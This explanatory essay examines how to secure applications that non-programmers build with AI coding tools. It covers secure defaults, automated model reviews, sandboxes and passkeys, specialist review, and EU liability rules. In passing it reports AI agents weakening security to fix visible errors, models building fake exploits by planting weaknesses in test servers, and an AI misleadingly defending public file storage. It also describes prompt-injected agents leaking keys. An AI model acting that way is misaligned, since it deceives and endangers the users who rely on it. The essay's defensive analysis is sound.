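If asking for production-ready code makes an application safer, a vendor can add the request to everyone's prompts. That would make it a secure default, a behaviour that is safe unless someone deliberately changes it, and the owner wouldn't need to know that the phrase matters. Other controls remove other decisions from the user:

| Control | What the user no longer has to judge | What can still go wrong |
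|---|---|---|
| Secure default | Which protections to ask for | Someone changes the default to make a feature work |
| Check that blocks publication | Whether a warning is serious | The check doesn't detect the flaw |
| Secret scanning | Whether a file contains a key or password | The secret has no recognizable form |
| Sandboxing | Whether each command is safe to run | The agent does damage within its limits |
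| Automated code review | Whether the code has a flaw | The reviewing model misses it or doesn't know the rule |
| Passkey | Whether a login page is genuine | The attacker uses some other trick |

The best secure defaults make a security mistake cause a problem that people can see. PostgreSQL, the database software in the earlier example, can refuse access to any row of a table unless a rule allows it. If the portal's database used this setting and the agent did not write a rule, customers would see an empty order page. The owner would notice at once and ask for a fix.

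But the agent might then fix the empty page by adding a rule that lets every customer read every order. In the replay experiment, the flaws that returned most often were those that had arisen when an agent fixed a visible error by weakening security. They returned in 48.1% of baseline runs, which the security instructions reduced to 25.9%. A secure default therefore also needs a check on the agent's changes to it.

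A check that blocks publication removes a decision that a warning would leave to the owner. Deng and colleagues recommend that a harness refuse to finish a task while a risk the agent has recognized is unresolved. If this had prevented all 90 failures in which the agent had recognized the risk, the flaw would have returned in 20.5% of all runs instead of 25.8%. Preventing the other failures would require a check that finds risks the agent hasn't noticed.

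A "publish anyway" button would weaken the control. For an owner who can't judge the warning, it would just be another approval prompt.

### A text search and a model-based review

The security guidance plugin for Claude Code has both a deterministic check, which always gives the same result for the same text, and a review by a second model. Anthropic's *Catch security issues as Claude writes code* describes how they work. The deterministic check is a text search:

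1. Claude writes or edits a file.
2. The plugin searches the new text for risky patterns. One of them is `.innerHTML =`, a command that can turn a visitor's text into working code on a web page. Users can add their own patterns, such as the characters at the start of a particular company's access keys.
3. If a pattern appears, the plugin adds a warning to the material that Claude reads before its next step. It does this once per session for each pattern in each file.
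4. Claude reads the warning and can change the code.

The text search needs no AI model and adds nothing to the cost of a session. A custom pattern for keys makes it a simple secret scanner, which the owner can use without being able to recognize a key. But the search can find a missing check only if its absence leaves some trace in the text. Anthropic gives an example of a custom pattern that looks for a command to fetch every record in a database shared by several organizations. A specialist could write a similar pattern for requests that fetch every order in the shop, but the owner couldn't, and might not know that one was needed.

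The model-based check looks at the meaning of the code:

1. The plugin records the state of the project when the user sends a request.
2. When Claude has finished, the plugin collects everything that changed, including changes made by commands.
3. It sends the changes to a separate run of Claude, with instructions only to find security problems. This reviewer starts from the changes, without the conversation that led to them.
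4. If the reviewer finds a problem, the plugin sends it back to the first Claude, which makes a correction.
5. After at most three rounds in a row, the plugin returns control to the user.

This review can find faults in access control. Anthropic says it covers "insecure direct object references", the technical name for the flaw in the shop portal. When Claude commits the code, a slower review also reads related files to check whether a suspected problem is real.

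Neither check blocks anything, and the owner has to find the plugin and install it. The model-based reviews also work only if the project uses Git, a version control system. Without it, they skip "silently", in Anthropic's word. A beginner who had installed the plugin but never set up Git would get no model-based review and no message saying so, and might be more confident than someone who had never heard of the plugin. An app builder could avoid this by running the review on every project and refusing to publish any project that hadn't been reviewed.

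### Sandboxes and passkeys

Sandboxing confines an agent to certain files and websites, so the user doesn't have to judge each command. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why an agent needs both limits. Without network limits, an agent compromised by prompt injection could send private keys to an attacker. Without file limits, it could alter the system to escape the sandbox and then reach the network.

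The operating system enforces these limits on every program the agent starts. This largely solves the problem of judging a command like `python3 setup.py`, because whatever the script contains, it can't change files outside the project or contact a site that isn't on the list. In the web version of Claude Code, sensitive credentials also stay outside the sandbox. A separate program checks each request to send code, for example to confirm that it goes to the right branch, before adding the credential.

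A sandbox would protect less against `git reset --hard`, which destroys unsaved work inside the project folder, where the agent is allowed to make changes. Automatic backups would help more. When the agent asks to contact a new site, the user still has to decide whether to allow it. A sandbox around the agent also doesn't fix a flaw in the portal, which goes on the public internet once the agent's work is done.

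Passkeys remove the need for the judgement that phishing training tries to improve. When someone creates a passkey for a website, their phone or computer generates a pair of cryptographic keys. The site stores the public key, and the private key stays on the user's device or in their password manager. At login, the site sends a random message and the device signs it with the private key, which proves that the user has the key without revealing it.

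The browser lets a passkey work only on the domain it was made for. If a phishing email leads to a convincing copy of the hospital's login page at a different address, the employee's device has no passkey for that address, so the employee can be fooled without giving away a login. This protects far better than training that lowers the click rate by 1.7 percentage points.

The protection disappears if the site also accepts a password, because an attacker can use the fake page to collect that instead. An attacker can also persuade someone to make a payment or install a program without stealing a login. Passkeys wouldn't help with the missing check in the shop portal, since the customer who changes 1041 to 1042 has logged in properly.

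### Should the maker carry the burden?

Security agencies were arguing for this shift before the term "vibe coding" existed. In April 2023, the American cybersecurity agency CISA and partner agencies, including Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), published guidance on software that is "secure by design". They argued that the burden of security shouldn't fall only on customers and that makers should take responsibility for their customers' security. Makers often sell products with unsafe default settings and a long guide to fixing them. The agencies wanted the default settings to be safe, with a guide to the risks of loosening them.

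The case for moving checks into the tool is strong for AI app builders because one change by the vendor reaches every customer. Deng and colleagues cite Lovable's report of more than 100,000 new applications a day in early 2026. If a built-in check saved users one minute per application, it would save about 1,700 hours a day. If ten engineers spent a year building the check, or roughly 18,000 hours, users would save that much time in 11 days. Most users couldn't have done the check in a minute, or at all.

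In March 2026, the NCSC applied similar reasoning to AI coding tools. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, said in a speech that such tools "must be designed and trained from the outset" not to introduce or spread vulnerabilities. In a blog post the same day, Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, made six proposals, which Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference* lists:

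- AI tools should write secure, hardened code by default.
- Organizations should demand proof of where a model came from, to guard against hidden backdoors.
- AI should review all code, whether a person or a model wrote it.
- Fixed rules should limit what code can do, even after an attacker has compromised it.
- Hosting platforms should protect against bad code by running it in a sandbox.
- AI should handle routine security work for every piece of software, including documentation, tests and threat models.

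None of the six relies on the person who requested the software to review its code. The fourth and fifth would limit the damage even if every review failed. For example, a host could stop the portal from contacting unknown sites or returning thousands of customer records to one visitor, though someone who changed the order number by hand could still read a few strangers' orders.

Relying on human review may also get harder as the amount of software grows. ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses* reports NCSC research which found that defects per line of code have stayed roughly constant while the amount of code in systems doubles every 42 months. At that pace, the number of defects and the number of skilled reviewers needed to keep up would both grow by about 22% a year.

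These are proposals, not requirements. The NCSC acknowledges in its blog post that "no one yet knows exactly what we need to introduce", as quoted in The Record's *Vibe coding could reshape SaaS industry and add security risks*.

### False alarms and cost

Automated reviewers raise many false alarms. Justin Cappos, a professor who helped develop the format of a US government competition for AI security tools, calls many AI-generated bug reports "a lot of junk" (NYU Tandon's *Claude Code Security Shows Promise, Not Perfection*). On Vercel's *DeepsecBench*, which scores models on the flaws they find and the accuracy of their reports, the leading model scored only 35.58, presumably out of 100.

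Anthropic's text search would raise a false alarm on Vonk's own website. The site's search page uses `innerHTML` once, with a comment that the search library has already made the text safe. Vonk can decide whether to trust the library, but most shop owners couldn't.

Testing suspected flaws automatically can remove most false alarms before anyone sees them. In the study by Deng and colleagues, AI auditors produced 2,125 distinct candidate flaws, 44% of which failed later checks. Another agent traced how an attacker might exploit each candidate and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site. It discarded the candidates that failed, and human experts rejected only 8% of the rest. The agent may have discarded some real flaws, but the method spares the owner most of the sorting.

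False alarms also matter less when they go to an agent that can fix the code, but the agent may break something that worked. When Zhao and colleagues had their agent identify likely vulnerabilities before writing each feature, the share of solutions that were both working and secure rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but the share that worked, whether or not they were secure, fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. A non-expert is usually better off with a broken feature than a hidden vulnerability, because they can see that the feature is broken and ask for a repair.

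Kabanov's threat model and security review took four to five times as much computing as writing the code alone. Human review can cost far more. Haynes estimates in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (2026) that Fable 5.1 produced verified secure solutions for about $10 each, while one run of the benchmark required roughly $7,800 of human review. If the run had 200 tasks, as in June, it produced about 75 secure solutions for $750. Kabanov's extra steps would then add at most about $3,000. They wouldn't replace the human review, because around half of his tasks still failed, but the shop owner's alternative to an automated review is their own review rather than a $7,800 expert one.

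Customers close to their usage limit may still turn off the cheaper check, because Anthropic's model-based reviews count towards that limit. Including the check in the price would remove this incentive.

### Can one model catch another's mistakes?

A reviewing model may miss the same flaws as the model that wrote the code, especially when both are versions of Claude. Starting fresh keeps the writer's reasoning from influencing the reviewer, but doesn't give the reviewer knowledge that the writer lacked. In Kabanov's tests, the separate review added only about four to seven points to the gain from threat modelling. That could mean the reviewer missed many of the remaining flaws, or that the model failed to correct those the reviewer found.

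However, models often do better when security is the task. On Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), which tests them on finding and patching security bugs, the leading model scored 80.36% in November. The tasks differ from those in SusVibes, but the contrast with the 37.4% there fits Kabanov's finding that models can often name a defence they don't use. A dedicated reviewer may help simply by directing attention to security.

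Using different models also helps avoid shared mistakes. Deng and colleagues ran every audit with both a Claude model and a GPT model, each with two sets of security instructions. Two outside researchers then examined 20 of the applications without seeing the results and found nothing the AI auditors had missed. The AI auditors also found 95.70% of the known flaws in Juice Shop, an application made for security practice. Its flaws are well documented, so the models may have seen some of them in training, though others became public later.

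This is encouraging for automated review of small web applications. The four audits took about 39 minutes of computing time per application, which would be too slow after every edit but reasonable before publication. Deterministic controls are still useful alongside the audits because the two fail for different reasons. For example, a sandbox enforces the same restrictions even when a model misunderstands the code.

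### Control, and rules no tool can know

Stricter tools can stop people from doing legitimate things. The shop owner may want a price list that anyone can read without logging in, and a check that blocks all public data would prevent that. An expert might also have a good reason to use a risky command, as Vonk did.

A secure default can allow exceptions but require the owner to make them deliberately and one at a time. For example, opening the price list to everyone shouldn't also open the order table. Anthropic's plugin gives users less precise control, because they can turn off a whole layer of checks but not an individual built-in check. Someone annoyed by one false alarm in the text search might therefore switch off all of its patterns. If an employer has installed the plugin through its central settings, only an administrator can disable it. This protects against staff switching off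 too much, but they then depend on someone else to deal with a false alarm.

Other rules depend on what the business wants. A page that lists every customer's orders is a serious flaw if customers can open it and an ordinary tool if only the owner can. The code doesn't show who the owner meant to have access. A model can guess that customers shouldn't see one another's orders, because that is true of nearly every shop. It has much less evidence for deciding whether a delivery driver should see customers' phone numbers.

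The plugin lets users write such rules in ordinary language. The owner could write that customers may read only their own orders, and that drivers may see names and addresses but not past purchases. The reviewing model would then check the code for violations of those rules, although Anthropic doesn't guarantee it will catch every one. If the owner mistakenly wrote that drivers may see everything, code that exposes every customer's purchases to drivers could pass the review.

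## What needs a specialist, and what can the user still judge?

The shop owner can't tell whether a database rule is correct, but nobody else can decide what the rule should achieve. Many review requests mix these two tasks. Rewording the request separates the part that depends on the business from the part that takes technical skill:

| Request as usually put | Question the owner can answer | Work left for tools or a specialist |
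|---|---|---|
| Review this access rule | Should one customer see another's orders? | Checking that the portal enforces the answer |
| Approve `git reset --hard` | Do you want to throw away today's changes? | Finding out which changes would be lost |
| Check the input validation | Can anyone order minus three mugs? | Refusing such orders everywhere |
| Assess the risk of a leak | What would it cost you if the customer list became public? | Choosing protections to match |
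| Review the login code | None | All of it |
| Review the encryption | None | All of it |
| Decide whether a reported flaw is exploitable | Usually none | Trying to exploit it |

Infosecurity Magazine's *How Security Leaders Can Safeguard Against Vibe Coding Security Risks* recommends asking people who aren't engineers simple questions such as "What's the worst that could go wrong?" A business owner can answer this for their own losses but may not realize that a criminal could use a list of customers' addresses and recent purchases to send each of them a convincing fake delivery notice.

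The question about minus three mugs concerns a business logic flaw, in which the software does something that makes no sense for the business. Infosecurity Magazine cites a payment feature that accepts negative amounts. Mackenzie Jackson of Aikido Security, which sells security tools, told the magazine that better AI tools will fix many other kinds of flaws more easily than business logic flaws. In the code review experiment described earlier, 45 of 66 people, most of them professional developers, never noticed that the code failed to check for a negative number, even after a warning. A shopkeeper could answer the question about the mugs immediately, but only if someone thought to ask it.

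### From an answer to a test

An app builder could turn the owner's answers into tests:

1. It asks whether one customer should be able to see another's orders, and the owner answers no.
2. It saves the answer as a rule and writes a test for it.
3. It runs the test after every change and refuses to publish the portal if the test fails.
4. It reports a failure in the words of the question, for example "One customer could open another customer's order."

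A simplified test might look like this:

```javascript
test('customers can open only their own orders', async () => {
  const anna = await createTestCustomer()
  const ben = await createTestCustomer()
  const order = await anna.placeOrder('blue mug')

  const annasView = await anna.open(`/orders/${order.number}`)
  const bensView = await ben.open(`/orders/${order.number}`)

  expect(annasView.status).toBe(200)   // the page opens
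  expect(bensView.status).toBe(404)    // "not found"
})
```

Ben does what the curious customer did at the start, when they changed 1041 to 1042. The line about Anna is also needed, because without it a portal that refused everyone would pass.

This test covers only the order page. Someone could still request the orders directly from the database, so the tool needs a second test for that route, and more for any other way of reaching an order. The tool should also check that the test works, which it can do by removing the access check from a private copy of the portal and running the test again. If the test still passes, it can't detect the flaw it was written for. The removed check is a seeded fault, used here to measure the tool's hit rate instead of a person's.

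The tool can end up asking too many questions. With four kinds of people (visitors, customers, drivers and the owner), four kinds of data, and separate permissions to read and change data, the owner would have to answer 32 questions. They would probably start ticking boxes without thinking, as people do with approval prompts. The tool could use safe defaults for rules that nearly every shop shares and ask only about those that vary, such as whether drivers see phone numbers.

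### Why the owner's control is real

An owner who approves an access rule without understanding it has no influence over who can see the orders. If the owner instead answers whether Ben should be able to see Anna's order, that answer determines what the portal must do. The owner of a buying club whose members share orders would say yes, and the test would then pass only if Ben could see it.

The owner also has what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, at least to this decision, because they know what either answer would mean for their customers. They can still make a bad choice, but it will be about their own business, and they can see its effect and change it later.

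### What takes a specialist

Login systems and cryptography can work in ordinary use and still be insecure, and asking the owner a plain question won't reveal the flaw. Infosecurity Magazine advises organizations to forbid home-made versions of either and require approved libraries and services. A specialist can then assess one login service instead of every builder's attempt.

System design also needs someone who thinks about how attacks spread. A specialist might ask what an attacker could reach after breaking into the search page, or whether the portal needs to store birthdays at all. The owner can help answer the second question, but may never have thought of it as a security matter.

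Confirming that a flaw is exploitable can take the most skill of all. Two flaws in PHP, a programming language used on nearly 70% of websites, show why it matters. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that in one of them, a request that hit its memory limit at the wrong moment could leave behind half-prepared data that PHP might later treat as valid. Under the right conditions, an attacker could use this to run code on the server without logging in.

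Experts had seen signs of the problem before. Calif's *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, an account by the security firm that reported the flaw, traces it to a related attack that the researcher Stefan Esser found in 2004. In 2020, someone reported a seemingly harmless memory fault to the PHP project. In 2024, specialists came across the same fault during an audit. According to heise online's *PHP security check uncovers critical vulnerabilities*, the audit apparently took almost two months and found 27 vulnerabilities. The specialists didn't prove that anyone could exploit the fault, so it went unfixed.

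### How models extend a specialist's reach

In August 2026, Calif found a way to exploit the fault within days of starting its own audit. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, questions based on Esser's earlier findings. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that researchers at Wiz, a Google-owned security company, independently found both flaws some weeks later with the help of models from OpenAI and Google. On October 21, PHP released fixes for both flaws, each of which had a severity score of 9.2 out of 10.

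Calif used only generally available models and no special tools, and thinks its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than the model. It also believes that every major lab had already audited PHP extensively with AI. If so, a strong model wasn't enough to find the flaws without the right questions. The comparison with the 2024 audit isn't entirely fair, since Calif could build on earlier work and was following a particular lead. Still, a few people working with a model produced something in days that years of reports and audits hadn't.

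Other people with AI models did much worse. *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability* (Taylor, 2026), published on the day of the release, describes thousands of supposed exploits on GitHub that didn't work against an ordinary PHP installation. In some cases, the model had added a serious weakness to the test server and then exploited it. Taylor almost certainly didn't test thousands of programs, so the count is only an impression. But the contrast with Calif fits the earlier evidence on AI assistance, because the people who published these exploits apparently couldn't tell that they were fake.

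Specialists can also turn what they know into reusable instructions. In *MAD Bugs*, Calif describes how its researchers gave Claude about 20 old security advisories on one part of PHP and built a reusable set of audit instructions from them. A specialist who had repaired access rules in a dozen shop portals could turn those repairs into similar instructions for an app builder, whose automated reviewer would then check every customer's portal for the same mistakes.

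Finding flaws has become cheap, at least for some experts. In July 2026, a Searchlight Cyber researcher spent $25 using an OpenAI model to find a flaw in WordPress that lets an attacker run code on the server, according to the company's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026). The $25 presumably doesn't include the researcher's experience. Fixing flaws can still be slow. The PHP repair changed about 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines, according to Pearlman's *PHP2Shell* (2026), and it took from early August to late October.

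### Too much code for too few reviewers

PHP's security team is a small group of volunteers and paid contractors. According to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), the team gives no verdict on a report until a member has read it and tried to reproduce the problem. This protects the project from acting on fake exploits like the ones Taylor found, but every report, good or bad, takes up a specialist's time.

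The number of reports has grown with the use of AI tools. Barron (2026), in *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*, announced that the PHP Foundation had temporarily added a developer to work through improvements that make PHP safer but don't count as vulnerability fixes. According to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026), the Foundation has blamed a shortage of specialists and its habit of deciding by consensus for slowing work on one flaw for months.

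Companies that review AI-written code describe a similar shortage. In *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) used AI models to collect and label practitioners' writing about code review from blogs and Reddit, and built from it a theory of how coding agents affect review. In their theory, more code means more work for each reviewer, so reviewers read less deeply, lose motivation and miss more. Shallow reviews also teach them less, which makes later reviews worse.

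The paper presents the theory as something to test, not as findings, and warns that its sources overrepresent enthusiastic early adopters and companies with something to sell. Its own GitHub data give less cause for concern. Among the agent-written changes that projects accepted, the share with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for changes written by people. But the person who started the agent was the only reviewer of 40.1% of agents' changes, compared with 21.5% for human changes. The figures also don't show how carefully anyone read the code.

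Surveys suggest that many organizations still depend on this kind of review. *Nearly all security bosses are worried about AI safety* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports one in which a third of security chiefs said they relied on manual code review before launch. Koul cites another, from a company that sells security tools, in which 62% of security teams found it harder to keep up with the volume of AI-generated code.

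A small rise in the amount of code can cause a very large delay. In the simplest model of a queue, where projects arrive at random and some take much longer than others, the average time from submission to decision is:

1 / (reviews possible per week − projects submitted per week)

Suppose a specialist can review five projects a week. With four submissions a week, builders wait one week on average. If AI tools raise submissions to 4.8 a week, a 20% increase, the average wait becomes five weeks. At six a week, the specialist never catches up, and after a year the backlog is 52 projects. But if only a third of those six projects need a specialist, the wait falls to less than two working days.

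### Where to spend a specialist's time

Koul and three colleagues describe non-technical builders at Thoughtworks, a software consultancy. Someone in its marketing department had used AI tools to build a prototype that assembled branded videos. When a team of AI engineers took over to expand it, the AI recommended two dangerous settings.

One proposal would have made the stored files public, including unreleased brand material. When the team objected, the AI defended it by claiming that every company did this, and offered a private alternative only after the team firmly refused. The other proposal would have let a service account create access tokens for databases and other systems that the task didn't need.

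A marketing employee could have prevented the first mistake by considering whether strangers should see an unreleased campaign. They could hardly have prevented the second without knowing what the "Access Token Creator" role allowed. In the account, engineers rather than the original builder caught both problems by asking the right question.

Thoughtworks responded with a written set of security rules for the AI, backed by automatic checks before deployment. For the longer term, Koul recommends templates with login, private storage and key handling already set up. The company released the finished video platform to 150 people at an internal event. Koul doesn't report how many flaws the new measures prevented, so the account offers good ideas but weak evidence that they work.

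Reviewing templates is an especially good use of a specialist's time. If a review takes 20 hours and 50 projects use the template, that is 24 minutes per project. But a mistake in the template would affect all 50, so it deserves a more thorough review than any single project would get. The platform should also alert the specialist if an agent changes the template's login code.

Sorting projects by risk determines which ones need individual attention:

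| Risk | Example | Check before release |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Price calculator with no login and no stored data | Automatic checks |
| Medium | Internal stock list built from an approved template | Automatic checks and tests of the builder's rules, with specialists examining a sample |
| High | The customer portal, or anything else that handles personal data, takes payments or has its own login | All of these checks, plus a specialist's review |

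A builder shouldn't have to estimate the risk, because that takes expertise they lack. They can say whether the project stores people's names or takes payments, and the platform can detect many of these features itself. A specialist should have to review a high-risk project before it goes public or receives real personal data. Until then, the builder can experiment with invented customer data.

Specialists can examine a random sample of medium-risk projects to test whether the sorting works. If they check 20 out of 200 and find no serious flaws, as many as 26 of the 200 could still plausibly have one. Sampling therefore gives little assurance about any individual project. It is mainly useful for finding mistakes that projects share, which specialists can then fix in the template.

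Some problems will come up after the sorting is done, so builders also need to know whom to contact, how soon to expect an answer and who can stop a release in the meantime. A failed test makes a good report because the specialist can repeat it. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) recounts how Calif, once it had a working demonstration of the PHP flaw, could go straight to Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation, and ask for an urgent meeting. OpenAI later drew on the PHP case for a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds. The plan lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, according to *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026).

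The shop owner has no security department. They could hire a freelance specialist to review the login, the database rules and the tests, or use an app builder that includes such a review for portals that store customer data. Either would cost money, but much less if the portal started from a template that a specialist had already examined.

### Will people go around the review?

A compulsory review can delay useful work, and people who are tired of waiting may build their application with a tool their employer hasn't approved. Many employees already break their employer's rules on AI, as described earlier, so some probably won't wait five weeks for a review.

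A stricter review can catch fewer flaws if it is so slow that people bypass it. Suppose a strict review would catch 80% of flawed projects, but 30% of all projects bypass it. If flawed projects are no more likely than others to bypass review, it catches only 56% of them. A faster review that would catch 65%, but that only 5% of projects bypass, catches 62%. Projects built elsewhere to avoid review may also miss the automatic checks and templates, so the real difference could be larger.

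The delay that review causes depends on what it covers. Many practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues expect faster approvals if only risky changes need a person's consent, and slower ones if every change does. The American city whose rules require IT staff to review all code from citizen developers has chosen the more cautious approach. That may work while there are few such projects, but it could produce long queues if building them becomes as common as making a spreadsheet.

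Koul advises making the secure way of working the easy one. An employee who gets a working login, a private database and a place to publish within minutes has little reason to look for another tool.

### When the specialist doesn't know the shop

Specialists have less context than the people who asked for the software. A reviewer of human-written code can ask the programmer why a feature works as it does. Agarwal and colleagues quote practitioners who complain that with AI-written code there may be nobody to ask, so they have to reconstruct what the code was meant to do. Even a careful reviewer might approve a page that shows drivers every customer's past purchases, assuming the owner wanted it.

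The owner's written answers fill much of this gap. If the owner has written that drivers may see only today's addresses, the specialist can judge the code against that rule instead of guessing. The specialist can also think of questions that neither the owner nor the tool had raised, such as whether a former customer's new flatmate should be able to open old orders through a shared email account, or who may change a customer's email address when that customer phones the shop. Discussing such cases for half an hour may be more useful than several hours of reading code.

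### Projects that need no specialist

Some projects can do so little harm that a specialist's review would be a waste. A page with the shop's opening hours is one example, and so is a calculator that works out how much paint a customer needs. A project like this can do without a specialist if all of the following are true:

- It stores and displays nothing private.
- It has no login and takes no payments.
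- It has no keys or connections that reach other systems.
- The platform isolates it from everything else and runs the automatic checks.
- The owner can take it offline at once without serious loss.

A tool may need a specialist's review even if only staff use it. A staff holiday planner may reveal medical appointments, and the Thoughtworks prototype contained valuable material long before any customer saw it. Koul says even small internal prototypes must meet the company's security standards. Teams could still meet that requirement without a specialist's review if the platform enforces the standards automatically.

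A low-risk project can also become high-risk. If the owner adds a form to the paint calculator so customers can get their results by email, the calculator starts collecting personal data. The owner may see this as a minor improvement, so the platform should detect the form and move the project into the high-risk group before the form goes live.

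## Who is responsible when a non-expert's review misses a flaw?

Suppose the shop owner publishes the portal without a specialist's review, and a thief uses the addresses it exposes to steal parcels from customers' doorsteps. An AI system wrote the flawed code, the vendor's terms made the owner responsible for checking it, and the owner checked it as well as they could. The customers will want someone to pay for the parcels, but it is harder to decide whether the owner also deserves blame.

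### Does the owner deserve the blame?

People who would hold the owner responsible can point out that the owner chose to publish the portal and profits from it, while the customers had no say in how the owner built it. The owner could also have prevented the thefts without finding the flaw, by hiring a specialist or continuing to take orders over the phone. A driver with bad eyesight may be unable to see a pedestrian in time, but we still blame the driver for deciding to drive.

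The comparison works only if the owner knew how unreliable their review was. Drivers usually know when they see badly, but an owner may reasonably assume that their review is useful if the vendor told them to do it, especially if the vendor advertises to people who can't program. Sterz and colleagues would excuse an owner who couldn't have known about the flaw. An owner who had read that most vibe-coded applications contain vulnerabilities, and published anyway, has a weaker excuse.

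Blame is also supposed to keep people careful, and this seems to work when they already know what to look for. In the six-week phishing experiment described earlier, threatening employees with compulsory training reduced repeated mistakes about as much as teaching them did. But Virk and Liu's non-programmers still missed serious flaws, even when they could earn a large bonus. The threat of blame might persuade the shop owner to hire a specialist, but it won't help them recognize a missing access check.

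In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how a person can be blamed for the failure of a machine that they only partly controlled. The person absorbs the blame and protects the machine's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Much of the blame went to the operators and the pilots, although automation had shaped what they could see and do.

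The shop owner is in a similar position, because the vendor chose the model, the harness and the default settings, but the owner pressed "publish". One reply is that the owner had much more control, since the pilots had only a few minutes to work out what was happening, while the owner could have taken weeks or not published at all. But extra weeks would do little for an owner who can't recognize the flaw, so this reply again depends on whether the owner knew they needed help. Another reply is that Elish's idea concerns blame, and the customers need compensation whether or not anyone deserves blame.

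Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) applies a related criticism to official rules. Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people can't reliably provide the oversight they require. As a result, the policies can make flawed systems seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. He proposed that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it and provide evidence that the planned oversight works.

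Imperfect oversight may still be better than none. In Yan's experiment, people without technical training blocked about 60% of the actions in which an agent went beyond its instructions. Green could answer that this is the kind of evidence he wants agencies to produce. A bigger problem for his proposal is that some users can't test their own oversight. A government agency may be able to do so before using an algorithm to decide who gets benefits, but a shop owner can't run an experiment on themselves. The vendor would have to run it on a sample of its customers.

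### What blame does to the vendor's incentives

If the owner bears the whole loss, the vendor has less reason to improve the product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that leaks from one vendor's applications cost $1 million a year, and a built-in check costing $100,000 a year would prevent half of those losses. The check would save $400,000 a year overall, but a vendor that pays for none of the losses saves nothing by building it. A vendor that pays a share of the losses saves that share of $500,000, so the check pays for itself once the share is above 20%.

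In theory, owners could put pressure on the vendor by switching to a safer product. Kemper (2025), in *When the Vibes Are Off*, doubts that this works well, because customers can't fully assess a product's security and often care more about other features. The owner who couldn't see the flaw in the portal also can't judge which of two app builders is more secure.

If the vendor had to pay for everything, the owner would have less reason to keep unnecessary data out of the portal or to think carefully about who should see what. Dividing the loss gives each of them a reason to do the part they can do. It also seems fairer than making either one pay for everything, though a court would struggle to work out the right percentages.

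### What the AI Act requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires some human overseers to be competent. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. This includes being able to understand what the system can and can't do, remain aware that they may rely on it too much, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it.

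Organizations that use these systems also have a duty to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give those people the support they need, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera images. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though there may be exceptions for purposes such as policing and border control. Competence is essential because two independent reviewers who each miss 95% of errors would still miss about 90% between them.

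None of this helps the shop owner, because these rules cover only high-risk systems. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes two kinds. The first is a product, or a safety component of a product, for which EU law requires an outside assessment. The second is a system that serves one of the purposes listed under eight sensitive areas. The list, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and law enforcement.

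Writing software isn't on the list, so most coding assistants and app builders appear to fall outside the high-risk rules. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are meant to help companies decide whether a system is high-risk. But the guidelines aren't binding, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

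A coding tool can still produce a high-risk system. If the shop owner asked for a program that uses AI to rank job applicants, the program would probably fall under the high-risk category of employment, and the owner could count as its provider. The owner, who can't read the code, would then be responsible for making sure that people can oversee the program.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight sensitive areas and to 2 August 2028 for products. Most systems that reach the market before those dates will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly.

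The same regulation weakened Article 4, which covers AI literacy for systems at every risk level. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Since 27 July 2026, they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among staff and others who use AI on their behalf. They must take account of people's technical knowledge and the context, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council explained that the stricter duty didn't suit every company and was a burden, particularly for smaller ones.

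An employer could probably meet this duty with a course, although the phishing trials give little reason to think a course would produce competent reviewers. The duty also doesn't require the vendor of an app builder to train the shop owner, because the shop owner is a customer rather than a member of its staff.

### When the shop owner becomes the manufacturer

Other EU laws make someone responsible for a product's security regardless of who reviewed it. Kemper writes that the Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of software products to design them to be secure, assess their risks and provide security updates for at least five years. The Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities from 11 September 2026. Most of the other duties start on 11 December 2027.

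A manufacturer can be anyone who develops software, or has someone else develop it, and markets it under their own name. The Act makes no exception for people who can't program. It generally doesn't cover ordinary websites, so the shop portal would probably fall outside it. But if the owner also sold electric heaters and used an AI system to build a phone app that switches them on remotely, the owner would be the app's manufacturer and have all of a manufacturer's duties.

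If the app has the same missing check as the portal, one customer could switch on another's heater and start a fire. The revised Product Liability Directive covers this kind of harm for products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to put it into national law. The injured customer would have to show that the app was defective and caused the damage, but not that the shop owner was careless.

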